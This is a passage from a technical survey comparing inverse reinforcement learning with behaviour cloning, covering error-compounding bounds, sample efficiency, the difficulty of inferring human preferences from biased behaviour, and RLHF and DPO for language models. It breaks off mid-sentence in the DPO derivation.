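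These large gains show that an imitator doesn't need a reward to handle new conditions of a familiar kind. However, the method requires demonstrations from every sampled environment, and the learner must be allowed to practise in each one. The reported averages cover conditions between the extremes that the learner trained on. Chae and colleagues also compared RIME only with other imitation methods, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reward inferred from the same varied demonstrations would have done better.

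RIME's policy doesn't receive the current gravity as an input, so it has to find behaviour that works throughout the range. No single policy could match the expert in both versions of the small problem, where the probability of "short" is 0.422 in one and 0.585 in the other. A policy that also took as input the probability k that "long" works could do so. If the imitator assumes that the log-odds of "short" change in a straight line with k, the two sets of demonstrations give

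log-odds of "short" = 1 − 1.313k

which is correct for every k. The slope is minus the soft value of the second state, the same quantity that the observer calculated to identify the reward. For this kind of change, the two approaches learn the same thing from the same data.

The two methods differ if x then becomes unavailable. Someone with the inferred reward can plan again and find that the expert would go short with probability 0.731 for any k. The fitted line doesn't take the availability of x as an input, so at k = ½ it still gives 0.585. A direct imitator would need demonstrations from an environment without x, or would have to plan too.

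## Whether going through a reward needs less data

Demonstrations take up an expert's time, so a method that needs fewer of them is preferable even when the environment stays the same. Many researchers expected inverse reinforcement learning to need fewer than cloning, because a cloned policy's mistakes can build up over an episode. Newer results show that cloning often avoids this problem. They also suggest that rewards have a different advantage, because a simple reward class can leave fewer policies to choose between.

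### Compounding errors

A cloned policy learns what to do only in the states the expert visited. If a cloned driving policy drifts towards the kerb, the recordings may contain no example of steering back. The policy then has to extrapolate, and a wrong action can take it further from the states the expert visited.

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010. Take an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, and let ε be the average probability per step that the clone would choose a different action in the expert's states. Over T steps, the probability of at least one disagreement is at most εT. In the worst case, a single disagreement costs the whole return, which is at most R, so

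expert's return − clone's return ≤ ε · T · R

If the reward at each step can be up to 1, then R = T and the bound is εT². Doubling the length of the episode can therefore quadruple the loss. Ross and Bagnell found a problem with only three states in which the loss does grow this fast.

Matching the expert's visits seemed to avoid the penalty. The return is the sum of visits times rewards, so if the learner's visits differ from the expert's by about ε at each step, their returns differ by an amount on the order of εT. Swamy and colleagues attribute this advantage to the practice the learner gets in the environment during training.

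However, ε measures a different error in each bound. For cloning, it is the rate of wrong actions in the expert's states, and for visit matching, it is how much the learner's own visits differ from the expert's. Comparing the two routes therefore also requires knowing how many demonstrations each needs to make its error small.

### Cloning with the logarithmic loss

If the policy class Π contains the expert's policy, the cloning error ε falls roughly in proportion to log|Π|/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Multiplying this by T² suggests that the number of demonstrations must grow with the square of the episode length. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra show that this is too pessimistic for a clone trained with the logarithmic loss. For a deterministic expert, they count errors over whole episodes:

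1. Let the expert act, and ask in each state what the clone would have done. Call the probability of at least one disagreement during the episode ρ.
2. If the two never disagree, the clone would have produced the same episode and earned the same return. The clone's expected loss is therefore at most R · ρ.
3. Now let the clone act, and ask what the expert would have done. This gives the same ρ, because the two are in identical states until they first disagree.
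4. Maximising the likelihood of the recordings brings the clone's distribution over whole trajectories close to the expert's. With a deterministic expert, this makes ρ small.

What happens after the first disagreement no longer matters, because the bound already assumes that the clone loses the entire return. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is

expert's return − clone's return ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

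As a fraction of the maximum return, the bound on the loss does not depend on the number of steps, T. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, it is 8.5%. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, the maximum return grows with T, so the bound on the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T².

This result requires that the class contain the expert's policy and that log|Π| not grow with the length of the episode. The second condition usually holds when one network chooses the actions at every step. If each step has its own policy, there is more to learn in longer episodes. The number of demonstrations needed to keep the loss below a fixed amount then depends on T as follows.

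| Expert and policy class | Total return at most 1 | Each step pays up to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic expert, one policy for all steps | no growth | T |
| Deterministic expert, separate policy for each step | T | T² |
| Random expert, one policy for all steps | no growth | T² |

The guarantee also improves more slowly with data when the expert randomises. The main term is √(σ² log|Π|/n), where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices change its expected return. In the small problem, σ² equals the variance of the expert's return, 0.131. If the expert randomises only between equally good actions, σ² is zero and the faster rate applies. In the worst case, the quadratic growth remains even for a learner that can practise in the environment and ask the expert for advice, so inferring a reward cannot remove it in general.

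The guarantee also weakens when no policy in the class matches the expert. If even the best policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε at each step, cloning with the indicator loss can lose on the order of εTR, however much data it has. Foster, Block and Misra leave open how much interaction helps in this case, but they cite earlier work in which IRL depended less on episode length when the learner knew the transitions or could practise.

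They tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, lengthening the episodes while keeping the expert's total reward constant. The clone's loss did not grow significantly. The clones used the same network design as the experts, so their policy class contained the expert's policy. In a third task, where the clone had to close brackets in the right order, the loss did grow with length. Longer sequences needed a more complex policy, which violated one of the guarantee's conditions.

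### Continuous actions

The argument requires the clone to match the expert's actions exactly, at least most of the time. A clone can do this when it chooses a move in a board game, but not when it chooses a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers a learner that must estimate a smooth function from exact samples. The learner's average error can fall in proportion to 1/n while the probability of an exact match stays at zero. The clone then disagrees with the expert in every episode, so a bound based on ρ gives no guarantee.

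They also prove that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even under conditions that seem favourable. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both with and without the expert in control. The learner must return a smooth policy whose randomness, if it has any, is the same in every state. For some families of tasks, the error on the expert's states can be as small as some εₙ after n demonstrations, but the loss in operation is at least of the order of

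min(1.05ᵀ · εₙ, c)

where c depends on how smooth the policy must be. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

The proof uses two possible environments, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own environment stable but would not stabilise the other, and there are too few recordings to tell which environment the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate neither expert. Any policy that imitates well enough on the recorded states makes one of the environments unstable, so small errors in that environment grow at every step.

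The proof limits the form of the final policy regardless of how the learner found it, so it applies to IRL methods that use only the recordings as well as to cloning. A learner that knows the transitions can avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the environment stable. Two-step learners often know the transitions, but so does an imitator that matches visits in a simulator, so the advantage comes from access to the environment rather than from the reward.

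Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways to avoid the result without such access. One is to commit to several actions at a time (action chunking). Another is a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise and can randomise differently in different states. Ordinary cloning also works if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough and the expert keeps the environment stable. If the environment may be unstable, no method that uses only recordings can avoid exponential growth in general.

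In a simulation of a deliberately difficult system, cloning with squared error drifted badly. A diffusion policy did better, and chunking improved it further, but over longer episodes they all did worse than doing nothing. The walking robot in Foster, Block and Misra's experiments also had continuous actions, but its clone's loss did not grow with episode length. Robot designers therefore have to consider exponential growth, but they should not expect it in every task.

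### A reward class as a restriction on policies

Even when errors do not compound, the learner needs more data when it has more policies to distinguish. A small reward class can help by ruling out many of them, which Swamy and colleagues call "policy space structuring". Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the two routes coincide when their classes match, which suggests that fitting a policy directly under the same restriction would have this benefit too.

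In the small problem, suppose ten demonstrations contain "short" six times, "long, then x" three times and "long, then y" once. Cloning with no restriction on the policy reproduces these frequencies. Fitting the one-parameter reward class, which gives "short" and x the same reward of θ, yields θ = log 4.5, or 1.504.

| | True expert | Cloning | One-parameter reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| short | 0.422 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
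| long, then x | 0.422 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| long, then y | 0.155 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| KL divergence from the expert to the learner | 0 | 0.065 | 0.015 |

Every reward in the class makes "short" and "long, then x" equally likely. The two-step learner therefore gives them equal probability, while the clone copies the six-to-three split in the data, which arose by chance. Both underestimate y by the same amount, so their divergences differ only because of that split.

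However, both policies have the same average return of 0.9 under the true reward, because the two trajectories whose frequencies the clone gets wrong have equal returns. The closer fit would help a planner predict how many people take each route, but it would not help someone who only wants a high return.

Now suppose the expert's true frequencies are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With unlimited data, cloning learns them exactly. The one-parameter reward still gives 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, since no value of θ can make "short" twice as likely as "long, then x". Its divergence from the expert stays at 0.051 however many demonstrations it receives.

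When the number of demonstrations n is large, statistical theory predicts that each parameter the learner estimates adds about 1/(2n) to the divergence. Cloning has two free parameters and the reward has one. With 100 demonstrations from the original expert, the typical divergences are about 0.010 for cloning and 0.005 for the reward. With the second expert, they are 1/n for cloning and 0.051 + 1/(2n) for the reward. Cloning therefore has the lower divergence after about ten demonstrations, though the approximation is rough for so few.

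### How fast inverse reinforcement learning improves

Earlier guarantees for IRL fell only as 1/√n, so halving the error took four times as many demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a faster rate in 2026 for min-max IRL with rewards that are weighted sums of d features. Their Theorem 4.4 says that once n is large enough, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor,

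KL(expert‖learner) ≤ KL(expert‖best in class) + (d∗/β) · log(1/δ)/n + a smaller term in 1/n²

The first term on the right is the error that arises when the reward class cannot express the expert's behaviour, such as the 0.051 above. When the class is well-specified and transitions are certain, the effective dimension d∗ equals βd, and the second term is proportional to d/n. Random transitions can make d∗ larger because the method compares raw feature totals, which include luck, such as the two extra scenic roads in the earlier example.

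The theorem assumes that features and weights are bounded and that different weights produce different behaviour. It does not require the expert to visit every part of the environment. A separate guarantee for fitting the reward by maximum likelihood needs no minimum number of demonstrations. But if no model in the class matches the expert, that guarantee depends on the largest ratio between the probability the expert gives a trajectory and the probability the best model gives it. This ratio can be infinite.

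Theorem 4.5 shows that estimates of the weights cannot improve at a faster rate. Even if the learner knows that the true weights lie in a tiny region, for some weights in that region its squared error is at least of order βd/n with probability at least one half. This squared error counts mistakes more heavily when they change behaviour more. In the small problem, the standard error of θ is about 0.87 with ten demonstrations and 0.28 with 100, so the estimate of 1.504 is well within the expected range.

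Cloning achieves the same d/n rate when the logarithm of the expert's policy is, up to normalisation, a weighted sum of d features. Which route needs less data therefore depends on whether the reward class or the policy class can describe the expert with fewer parameters. This is why, computation aside, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prefer IRL when a reward describes the expert more simply and cloning when a policy does.

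They also note that a learner judged only by its return need not reproduce the expert's distribution of trajectories. It is enough for the learner to do nearly as well as the expert under every reward in a class that contains the true one, as in Abbeel and Ng's guarantee.

### Learning from correct demonstrations

An expert's behaviour can be far more complicated than the reward behind it. A mathematics problem may have millions of correct written solutions, and which one a teacher writes depends on habits of wording unrelated to correctness. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that see one correct answer to each question and only have to produce some correct answer to new ones. The motivation is training language models on example answers, which a later section covers.

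In the simplest example, every answer to every question is correct, so a learner that knows this can perform perfectly without demonstrations. But if there are infinitely many questions, the learner cannot clone a particular expert, because no number of demonstrations will reveal how often the expert gives each answer to the questions it has not yet answered.

Maximum likelihood can fail even when the correct answers are known to follow one of a few rules. Suppose each question can be answered 0 or 1, and there are two possible rewards. Under the first, only 0 is correct, and under the second, both answers are. The first reward is the true one, so every demonstration shows a 0. A policy that answers 0 to the demonstrated questions and 1 to all others is allowed under the second reward, and it gives the demonstrations the highest possible likelihood. If most new questions were not in the demonstrations,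 this policy is nearly always wrong. A policy that always answers 0 gives the demonstrations the same likelihood, so maximising likelihood does not favour it.

Assuming that the expert chooses evenly among the correct answers shrinks the policy class, but learning can fail if the expert does not choose evenly. Suppose a question has 20 possible answers, of which 11 are correct under reward A and ten under reward B. Only one answer is correct under both, and the expert always gives that one. Its probability under an even choice is 1/11 for A and 1/10 for B, so maximum likelihood selects B. If A is the true reward, the resulting policy is right only 10% of the time, and more data will not help.

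Joshi and colleagues avoid both failures by keeping a weight for every candidate reward, each starting at 1. For each question, the learner does the following:

1. It adds up, for each possible answer, the weights of the rewards that count it as correct, and gives the answer with the largest total.
2. It sees the expert's answer, but nobody says whether its own was correct.
3. It sets to zero the weight of every reward under which the expert's answer is wrong.
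4. It doubles the weight of every reward under which the expert's answer is right but its own is wrong.

In the two examples above, the learner answers correctly from the start. In one, the answer 0 has a total weight of 2 and the answer 1 has a weight of 1. In the other, the answer that A and B share has twice the weight of any other. To see the weights change, suppose three rewards disagree about answers p and q, the learner breaks a tie by choosing p, and the expert then gives q.

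| Correct answers under the reward | Weight before | Weight after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| q only | 1 | 2 |
| p and q | 1 | 1 |
| p only | 1 | 0 |

After seeing the expert's choice, the learner gives more weight to the possibility that p was wrong, although the choice does not prove it. The total weight is still 3. It can never rise, because the learner chooses the answer with the most weight and so removes at least as much weight in the third step as it adds in the fourth.

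This limits the number of mistakes. If the expert is always correct, the true reward's weight never drops to zero and doubles with every mistake the learner makes. After M mistakes, that weight is 2ᴹ, which cannot exceed the initial total weight of |F|, the number of candidate rewards. So M is at most log₂|F|, or nine mistakes for 1,000 candidates, over any number of questions. Without the doubling, a simple majority vote among the rewards that fit the data can make a number of mistakes proportional to |F|.

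To get a single policy, the learner goes through n demonstrations once, saves the rule it was using at each point, and picks one of these rules at random for each new question. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate is at most

(16 log|F| + 12 log(2/δ)) / n

With 1,000 rewards and δ = 0.05, about 1,550 demonstrations guarantee an error rate below 10%, however many answers are possible. If the expert is imperfect, a gentler version of the update keeps the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's on the order of √(Δ log|F|/n) + log|F|/n, where Δ is how far the expert falls short of the best possible performance. Syed and Schapire's 2007 work on apprenticeship learning already implied a similar result, but with the slower 1/√n rate even when the expert is perfect.

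Joshi and colleagues extend the result to tasks with several steps and deterministic transitions by treating a whole sequence of actions as one answer. In the small problem, an expert who never errs might go short nine times in ten or one time in ten. To get the highest return, a learner only has to find out that going long and picking y is a mistake, not how often the expert goes short.

This result supports modelling rewards but not the two-step route, because the learner never settles on one reward and so is imitating directly. Joshi and colleagues say that demonstrations alone cannot reveal the true reward in this setting either. The learner still has to know a class that contains the true reward and update a weight for every member. For neural networks with N parameters of 32 bits each, the class can have 2³²ᴺ members. The limit of 32N mistakes still holds, but no computer could store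 that many weights.

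## Whether the two steps can do better than the expert

Most of the guarantees in the previous section limit how far a learner falls short of its expert. But a machine meant to drive more safely than people do, or to advise them on choices they often regret, has to do better than the people it learns from. A learner that copies a person also copies their mistakes, while one that knows what the person was trying to achieve could pursue it more reliably. For researchers who hope to infer human values from human behaviour, this is the most important argument for inferring a reward.

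Suppose "short" pays 1.2 instead of 1, and nothing else in the small problem changes. Going short is now the best plan. The soft-optimal expert still goes long slightly more often than short, with probability 0.528, because "long" leads to a second choice and has a soft value of 1.313. The table compares four learners that have unlimited recordings. The third learner also knows that "long" and y pay nothing.

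| What the learner does | Resulting behaviour | Average return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clones the expert, slips included | a mixture of all three routes | 0.952 |
| Copies the expert's likeliest action at each step | long, then x | 1 |
| Infers the reward and plans greedily | short | 1.2 |
| Plans greedily on the log-policy reward | short | 1.2 |

Under the log-policy reward, "short" is worth −0.751 and "long, then x" is worth −0.638 − 0.313 = −0.951, so the fourth learner finds the best plan without knowing the true reward of any action. Because transitions are deterministic here, a learner could also find this plan without a reward, by choosing the expert's most likely complete route. The expert goes short in 47% of episodes and takes "long, then x" in 39%. The improvement therefore comes from planning over the whole episode and from assuming that the expert's randomness is noise that a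 learner should remove.

The recordings cannot confirm that assumption. In the economists' interpretation, the expert responds correctly to shocks that the observer cannot see, and the average benefit is the soft value of the starting state, log(e^1.2 + e^1.313) = 1.951. If that interpretation is right, a learner that always goes short on the expert's behalf lowers the average benefit from 1.951 to 1.2.

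### The model of mistakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the general argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). Researchers normally prefer the model that predicts behaviour more accurately. But a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a machine to mimic that person. To do better, the machine needs to know which parts of the behaviour to discard, and this comes from an explicit model of the person's mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair".

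To show that the difficulty isn't a shortage of data, Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy goal inference problem" is to use this table to find any reasonable account of what the person wants, even an approximate one. More recordings would not help, because the table already predicts every action. In the small problem, the table consists of the probabilities 0.472 for "short" and 0.731 for x, and both readings of the expert's randomness fit them exactly.

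Christiano thinks researchers have made very little progress on the general problem. Existing models of error are simple, usually random noise with a bias towards better actions, whereas human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. He doubts that describing how people depart from rationality is any easier than describing their behaviour completely. Ordinary machine learning cannot find a description of these departures, because predictive accuracy doesn't show which decisions were good.

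He accepts that the approach works for narrow tasks when people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right, as in driving from one place to another. He doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company. He also calls inverse reinforcement learning clearly powerful for matching an expert, so his argument is only about doing better than one.

### Any reward can explain any behaviour

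Mindermann and Armstrong formalize the difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is a function that turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and limitations. The observer knows the environment and the person's policy perfectly, and wants to split the policy into the reward and the planner.

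Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. This holds because a planner can return the observed policy whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward.

Suppose a person always goes long and picks x, although "short" pays 1.2. All of the following explanations predict this behaviour perfectly:

| The person's planner | The person's reward | Best plan under that reward |
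| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeks a high return but underrates "short" | 1.2 for "short", 1 for x, 0 otherwise | short |
| Ignores the reward and always goes long, then picks x | 0 for everything | any plan |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for "long" and x, 0 otherwise | long, then x |
| Does the reverse of the planner in the first row | −1.2 for "short", −1 for x, 0 otherwise | long, then y |

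Mindermann and Armstrong call the second and third pairs degenerate. In the third, everything the person does counts as exactly what they want. Its reward has the same form as the one Ciosek used for imitation, and a learner that plans with it will repeat the person's error. The fourth pair reverses both the planner and the reward, so it still produces the same behaviour. A learner that adopts this reward gets a true return of zero.

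Watching the person in a second environment does not solve this problem. The identification results described earlier assumed that the observer knew how rewards lead to behaviour, but here the planner is also unknown.

A cautious policy cannot fully protect the learner either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an earlier version of the paper, that any policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have. In the small problem, a policy with a true return of v has a regret of 1.2 − v under the true reward and v under the negative of that reward. These sum to 1.2, so at least one of them is 0.6 or more, which is half of the maximum regret of 1.2.

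### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose we have the simplest pair that fits the person's behaviour.

1. A short extra program can run the planner on the reward, which gives the policy.
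2. Another short program can turn that policy into a degenerate pair. It can attach a zero reward to a planner that always returns the policy, or give a reward of 1 to every action in the policy.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair of all.

Adding two minus signs to the true pair produces the reversed one, so the two are also about equally simple. We therefore cannot use a preference for simplicity to determine whether the person wants something or wants to avoid it. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because one could design an artificial language in which the true pair has the shortest description.

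Mindermann and Armstrong go further and argue that the true pair is probably much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify every bias precisely. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds when somebody presents the case differently. Their claim is a conjecture, since proving it would require a formal definition of a reasonable explanation. But the tie between the true pair and its reverse shows that simplicity alone does not solve the problem.

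They conclude that the observer has to add normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as approximately rational. People seem to share such assumptions, because they often agree about when somebody else is behaving irrationally.

In earlier work, Owain Evans and colleagues used a few assumptions to infer simulated people's tastes in restaurants together with their planning errors, and it worked reasonably well. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the observer considered only six planners, none of which worked against the person's own interests. Even then, some of the conclusions could not be narrowed to one explanation. For example, either the person's choices were very noisy or the person failed to anticipate temptation.

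### How much error each assumption tolerates

In practice, observers avoid the theorem by assuming exact optimality, ordinary values or a soft-optimal policy, none of which describes people exactly. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how far an expert can depart from each assumption before the observer reaches a wrong conclusion, even with unlimited data. They count a conclusion as correct if the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order.

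| Assumption | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact optimality | none | none |
| Ordinary values, exp(Q∗/β) | any, if the expert sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | a wrong temperature |
| Soft-optimal | a wrong temperature, and others with no simple description | a wrong temperature |

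The assumption of ordinary values allows for the most error by the expert. If an expert takes the best actions most often in every state, the details of the noise do not affect which policy the observer considers best. But an observer could also surpass this expert without inferring a reward, by always copying the expert's most likely action. For the errors this assumption allows, inferring a reward therefore leads to no better policy than direct imitation, provided that the environment stays the same and the data are unlimited.

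The expert in the 1.2 problem falls outside that range because its most likely first action is not the best one. An observer who wrongly assumes ordinary values will attribute the expert's frequent choice of "long" to the reward for x alone, and infer that "short" has a reward of 0.887. A greedy learner then chooses "long" and then x, for a return of 1. With the correct assumption, the same recordings would have led to a return of 1.2.

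Skalse and Abate also found that none of the three assumptions is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Their first paper required the learned reward to have exactly the right optimal policies, and they expected small errors in the discount factor or transition probabilities to have small effects. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. They proved that even the smallest error in the discount factor or transition probabilities can lead to a distance of at least 0.5.

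Suppose the expert in the 1.2 problem has a discount factor of 0.99, but the observer assumes no discounting. Under that assumption, a reward of 100 for "long", −99 for x, −100 for y and about 1.21 for "short" fits the recordings perfectly. At the true discount factor, this reward makes "long, then x" worth 100 − 0.99 · 99 = 1.99, so a greedy learner prefers it to "short", even though "long, then x" is truly worth 0.99 and "short" is worth 1.2.

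An observer who knows that "long" and y have zero reward would rule out this reward and infer 1.213 for "short", which is very close to the truth. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the rewards in this way, but warn that the restricted class must still contain the true reward. Their theorems describe what could go wrong when every reward is possible, so they do not show that such errors are typical.

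They reach a similar conclusion about small errors in the observed policy. If behaviour varies smoothly with the reward, no guarantee can rule out a distance close to 1. In the small problem, an expert who values x at 0.01 more than y picks x 50.25% of the time, and one who values it at 0.01 less picks it 49.75% of the time. Opposite preferences therefore produce nearly the same behaviour. Mistaking one expert for the other would matter little here, because x and y differ so little in value. With a temperature of 100, however, a difference of 1 would produce the same split. An expert who picks x 73% of the time is much harder to mistake for one who prefers y.

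### Procrastinators and smokers

Human errors are often systematic, so they do not average out as random noise does. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans give several examples in *Model mis-specification and inverse reinforcement learning* (2017). In one, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. A rational person would do it on the first day or never. After watching her put it off for six days, an observer who assumes she is rational apart from random noise becomes very confident that she does not care about the task. When she finally does it, the observer attributes all her behavior to noise and learns almost nothing about how much the task mattered to her. An observer who allows that Alice may procrastinate because she gives too much weight to the immediate future never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

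A model with the wrong explanation of someone's behaviour can even predict it more accurately than a model with the right one. Suppose somebody does a boring job for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which the person enjoys boring jobs predicts 99% of the actions correctly. A model that includes the true goal but makes small errors about how the person plans may predict fewer of them correctly.

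Complete data would remove some of these difficulties. Rohin Shah, who edited a series that reprinted both this essay and Christiano's, notes that short recordings of each person would not be a problem if one had the person's entire policy. But Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker called Bob who would go on smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, yet he may be addicted or in denial about the risks. One could reply that Bob does prefer smoking and only believes he doesn't. His behaviour cannot settle this question, which a machine designed to help him would need to answer.

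### Learning the mistakes from data

Even if nobody can write down all human biases, a neural network might be able to learn them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this with simulated people in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. The simulated people moved around random 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. Some planned optimally. Others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, took long detours to avoid temptation, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type also had a noisy version.

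The learner used a neural network as the planner, and the researchers assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in all mazes. Since the theorem rules out learning the planner and the reward from behaviour alone, they tried two further assumptions:

- **Some rewards are known.** The network learns how the demonstrator plans from 7,000 examples with known rewards. The researchers then hold the planner fixed and infer the rewards in another 1,000 mazes.
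- **The demonstrator is close to optimal.** The network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal planner. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour.

For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate either an optimal or a noisy planner, without letting it adapt to the demonstrator. The table gives the return from planning optimally on the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

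| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed noisy | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, starting near optimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Noisy | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Noisy and easily tempted | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
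| Average of all 12 types | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

On average, learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner reached 98.1%, about ten points above the learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their figures support this for demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner usually did better even though it ignored the demonstrators' biases. With the purely noisy demonstrator, however, the exact planner reached only 8.7%, and its average over all 12 types of demonstrator was 71.9%, well below both learned planners.

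In these mazes, ignoring noise did far more harm than ignoring a bias. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square still reveals where it is. This may not hold for tasks where a bias leads people to the wrong destination.

The researchers also tried learning the planner and the rewards together without initially assuming that the demonstrator was close to optimal. Planning on the inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum, but this version predicted behaviour better than the others. When the researchers moved the walls of the mazes, it correctly predicted 72.4% of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that initially assumed a near-optimal demonstrator. This is what one would expect from Christiano's argument, because a planner and a reward can predict actions well together even when the reward is meaningless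 on its own.

The researchers simulated all of the demonstrators and chose their biases. People may also plan differently in different tasks, which would violate the assumption that lets the learner apply what it learned in one maze to another.

### When a rough model of noise is enough

In a later interview with Daniel Filan for AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Shah viewed the simple noise model more favourably. He mostly agreed that a model of behaviour needs only to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one. The model with ordinary values does both. He expected it to need more data than a model that included the right biases, and to wrongly treat systematic mistakes as preferences. But when mistakes are mostly random, neither problem prevents a learner from improving on the expert.

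The 1.2 problem is such a case if the expert's slips are noise, though the improvement still requires enough data. To learn that "short" is better than "long, then x", the fourth learner in the first table has to detect that the expert takes the first route more often. With 100 demonstrations, sampling error would hide this difference about 18% of the time. The estimated gap between the two plans would be twice its standard error at around 470 demonstrations. An observer with a smaller reward class could need fewer, for the reasons given in the previous section.

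A bias can even make a reward easier to infer if the observer knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person can head for one of two rewards at the risk of falling into a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about which one the person prefers. An optimistic person risks the hole and goes towards the larger reward, which reveals the preference. An observer who knows about the optimism can plan a safer course for that person, but one who assumes the person is rational may conclude that the person doesn't mind the hole.

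## Evidence from language models

In many of the robot and driving experiments described so far, a learner that inferred a reward also had other advantages, such as practice in the environment or knowledge of its transitions. Language models allow a cleaner comparison. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the state, so every transition is certain and known in advance, and the model can practise just by generating text.

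Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual way to train a language model on demonstrations, is behaviour cloning. Developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and maximise the log-likelihood of expert responses to a set of prompts. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), also presents the alternative of finding the reward whose soft-optimal policy makes those responses most likely. They point out that this alternative assumes a complete list of the available responses. They put the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 at 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10²⁷⁰ different responses of 53 tokens, too many to plan over exactly even when transitions are deterministic.

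The small problem already has this form. "Short" is a complete response of one token, and "long" must be followed by x or y.

### Why a reward model looks redundant

Most of the careful experiments use preferences instead of demonstrations. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to these choices, usually assuming that

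P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Here r(τ) scores a whole response τ. The language model is then trained on that reward by reinforcement learning. RLHF therefore has the same steps as two-step inverse reinforcement learning, except that it learns the reward from comparisons instead of demonstrations.

Several of the researchers who had proposed restarting from the expert's states asked what the reward model contributes. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) begins with an objection from information theory. According to the data-processing inequality, processing data can lose information about its source but cannot add any. The reward model learns human preferences only from the human choices, so scoring the language model's new responses adds no information about those preferences. A method that fits the policy directly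 to the choices should therefore have at least as much information to use.

Yet they found that developers of the most capable models almost always used the two steps, and that the two steps also did better in academic, industrial and open-source comparisons.

### Direct preference optimisation

The best-known direct method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It applies the change of variables behind the log-policy reward to preference data. Suppose the second step of RLHF maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. Its exact solution is

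π(τ) = π_ref(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z depends only on the prompt. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(τ) = β log[π(τ)/π_ref(τ)] + β log Z

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so log Z cancels when one subtracts their rewards. Writing τ⁺ for the preferred response and τ⁻ for the rejected one, DPO therefore chooses the policy that maximises

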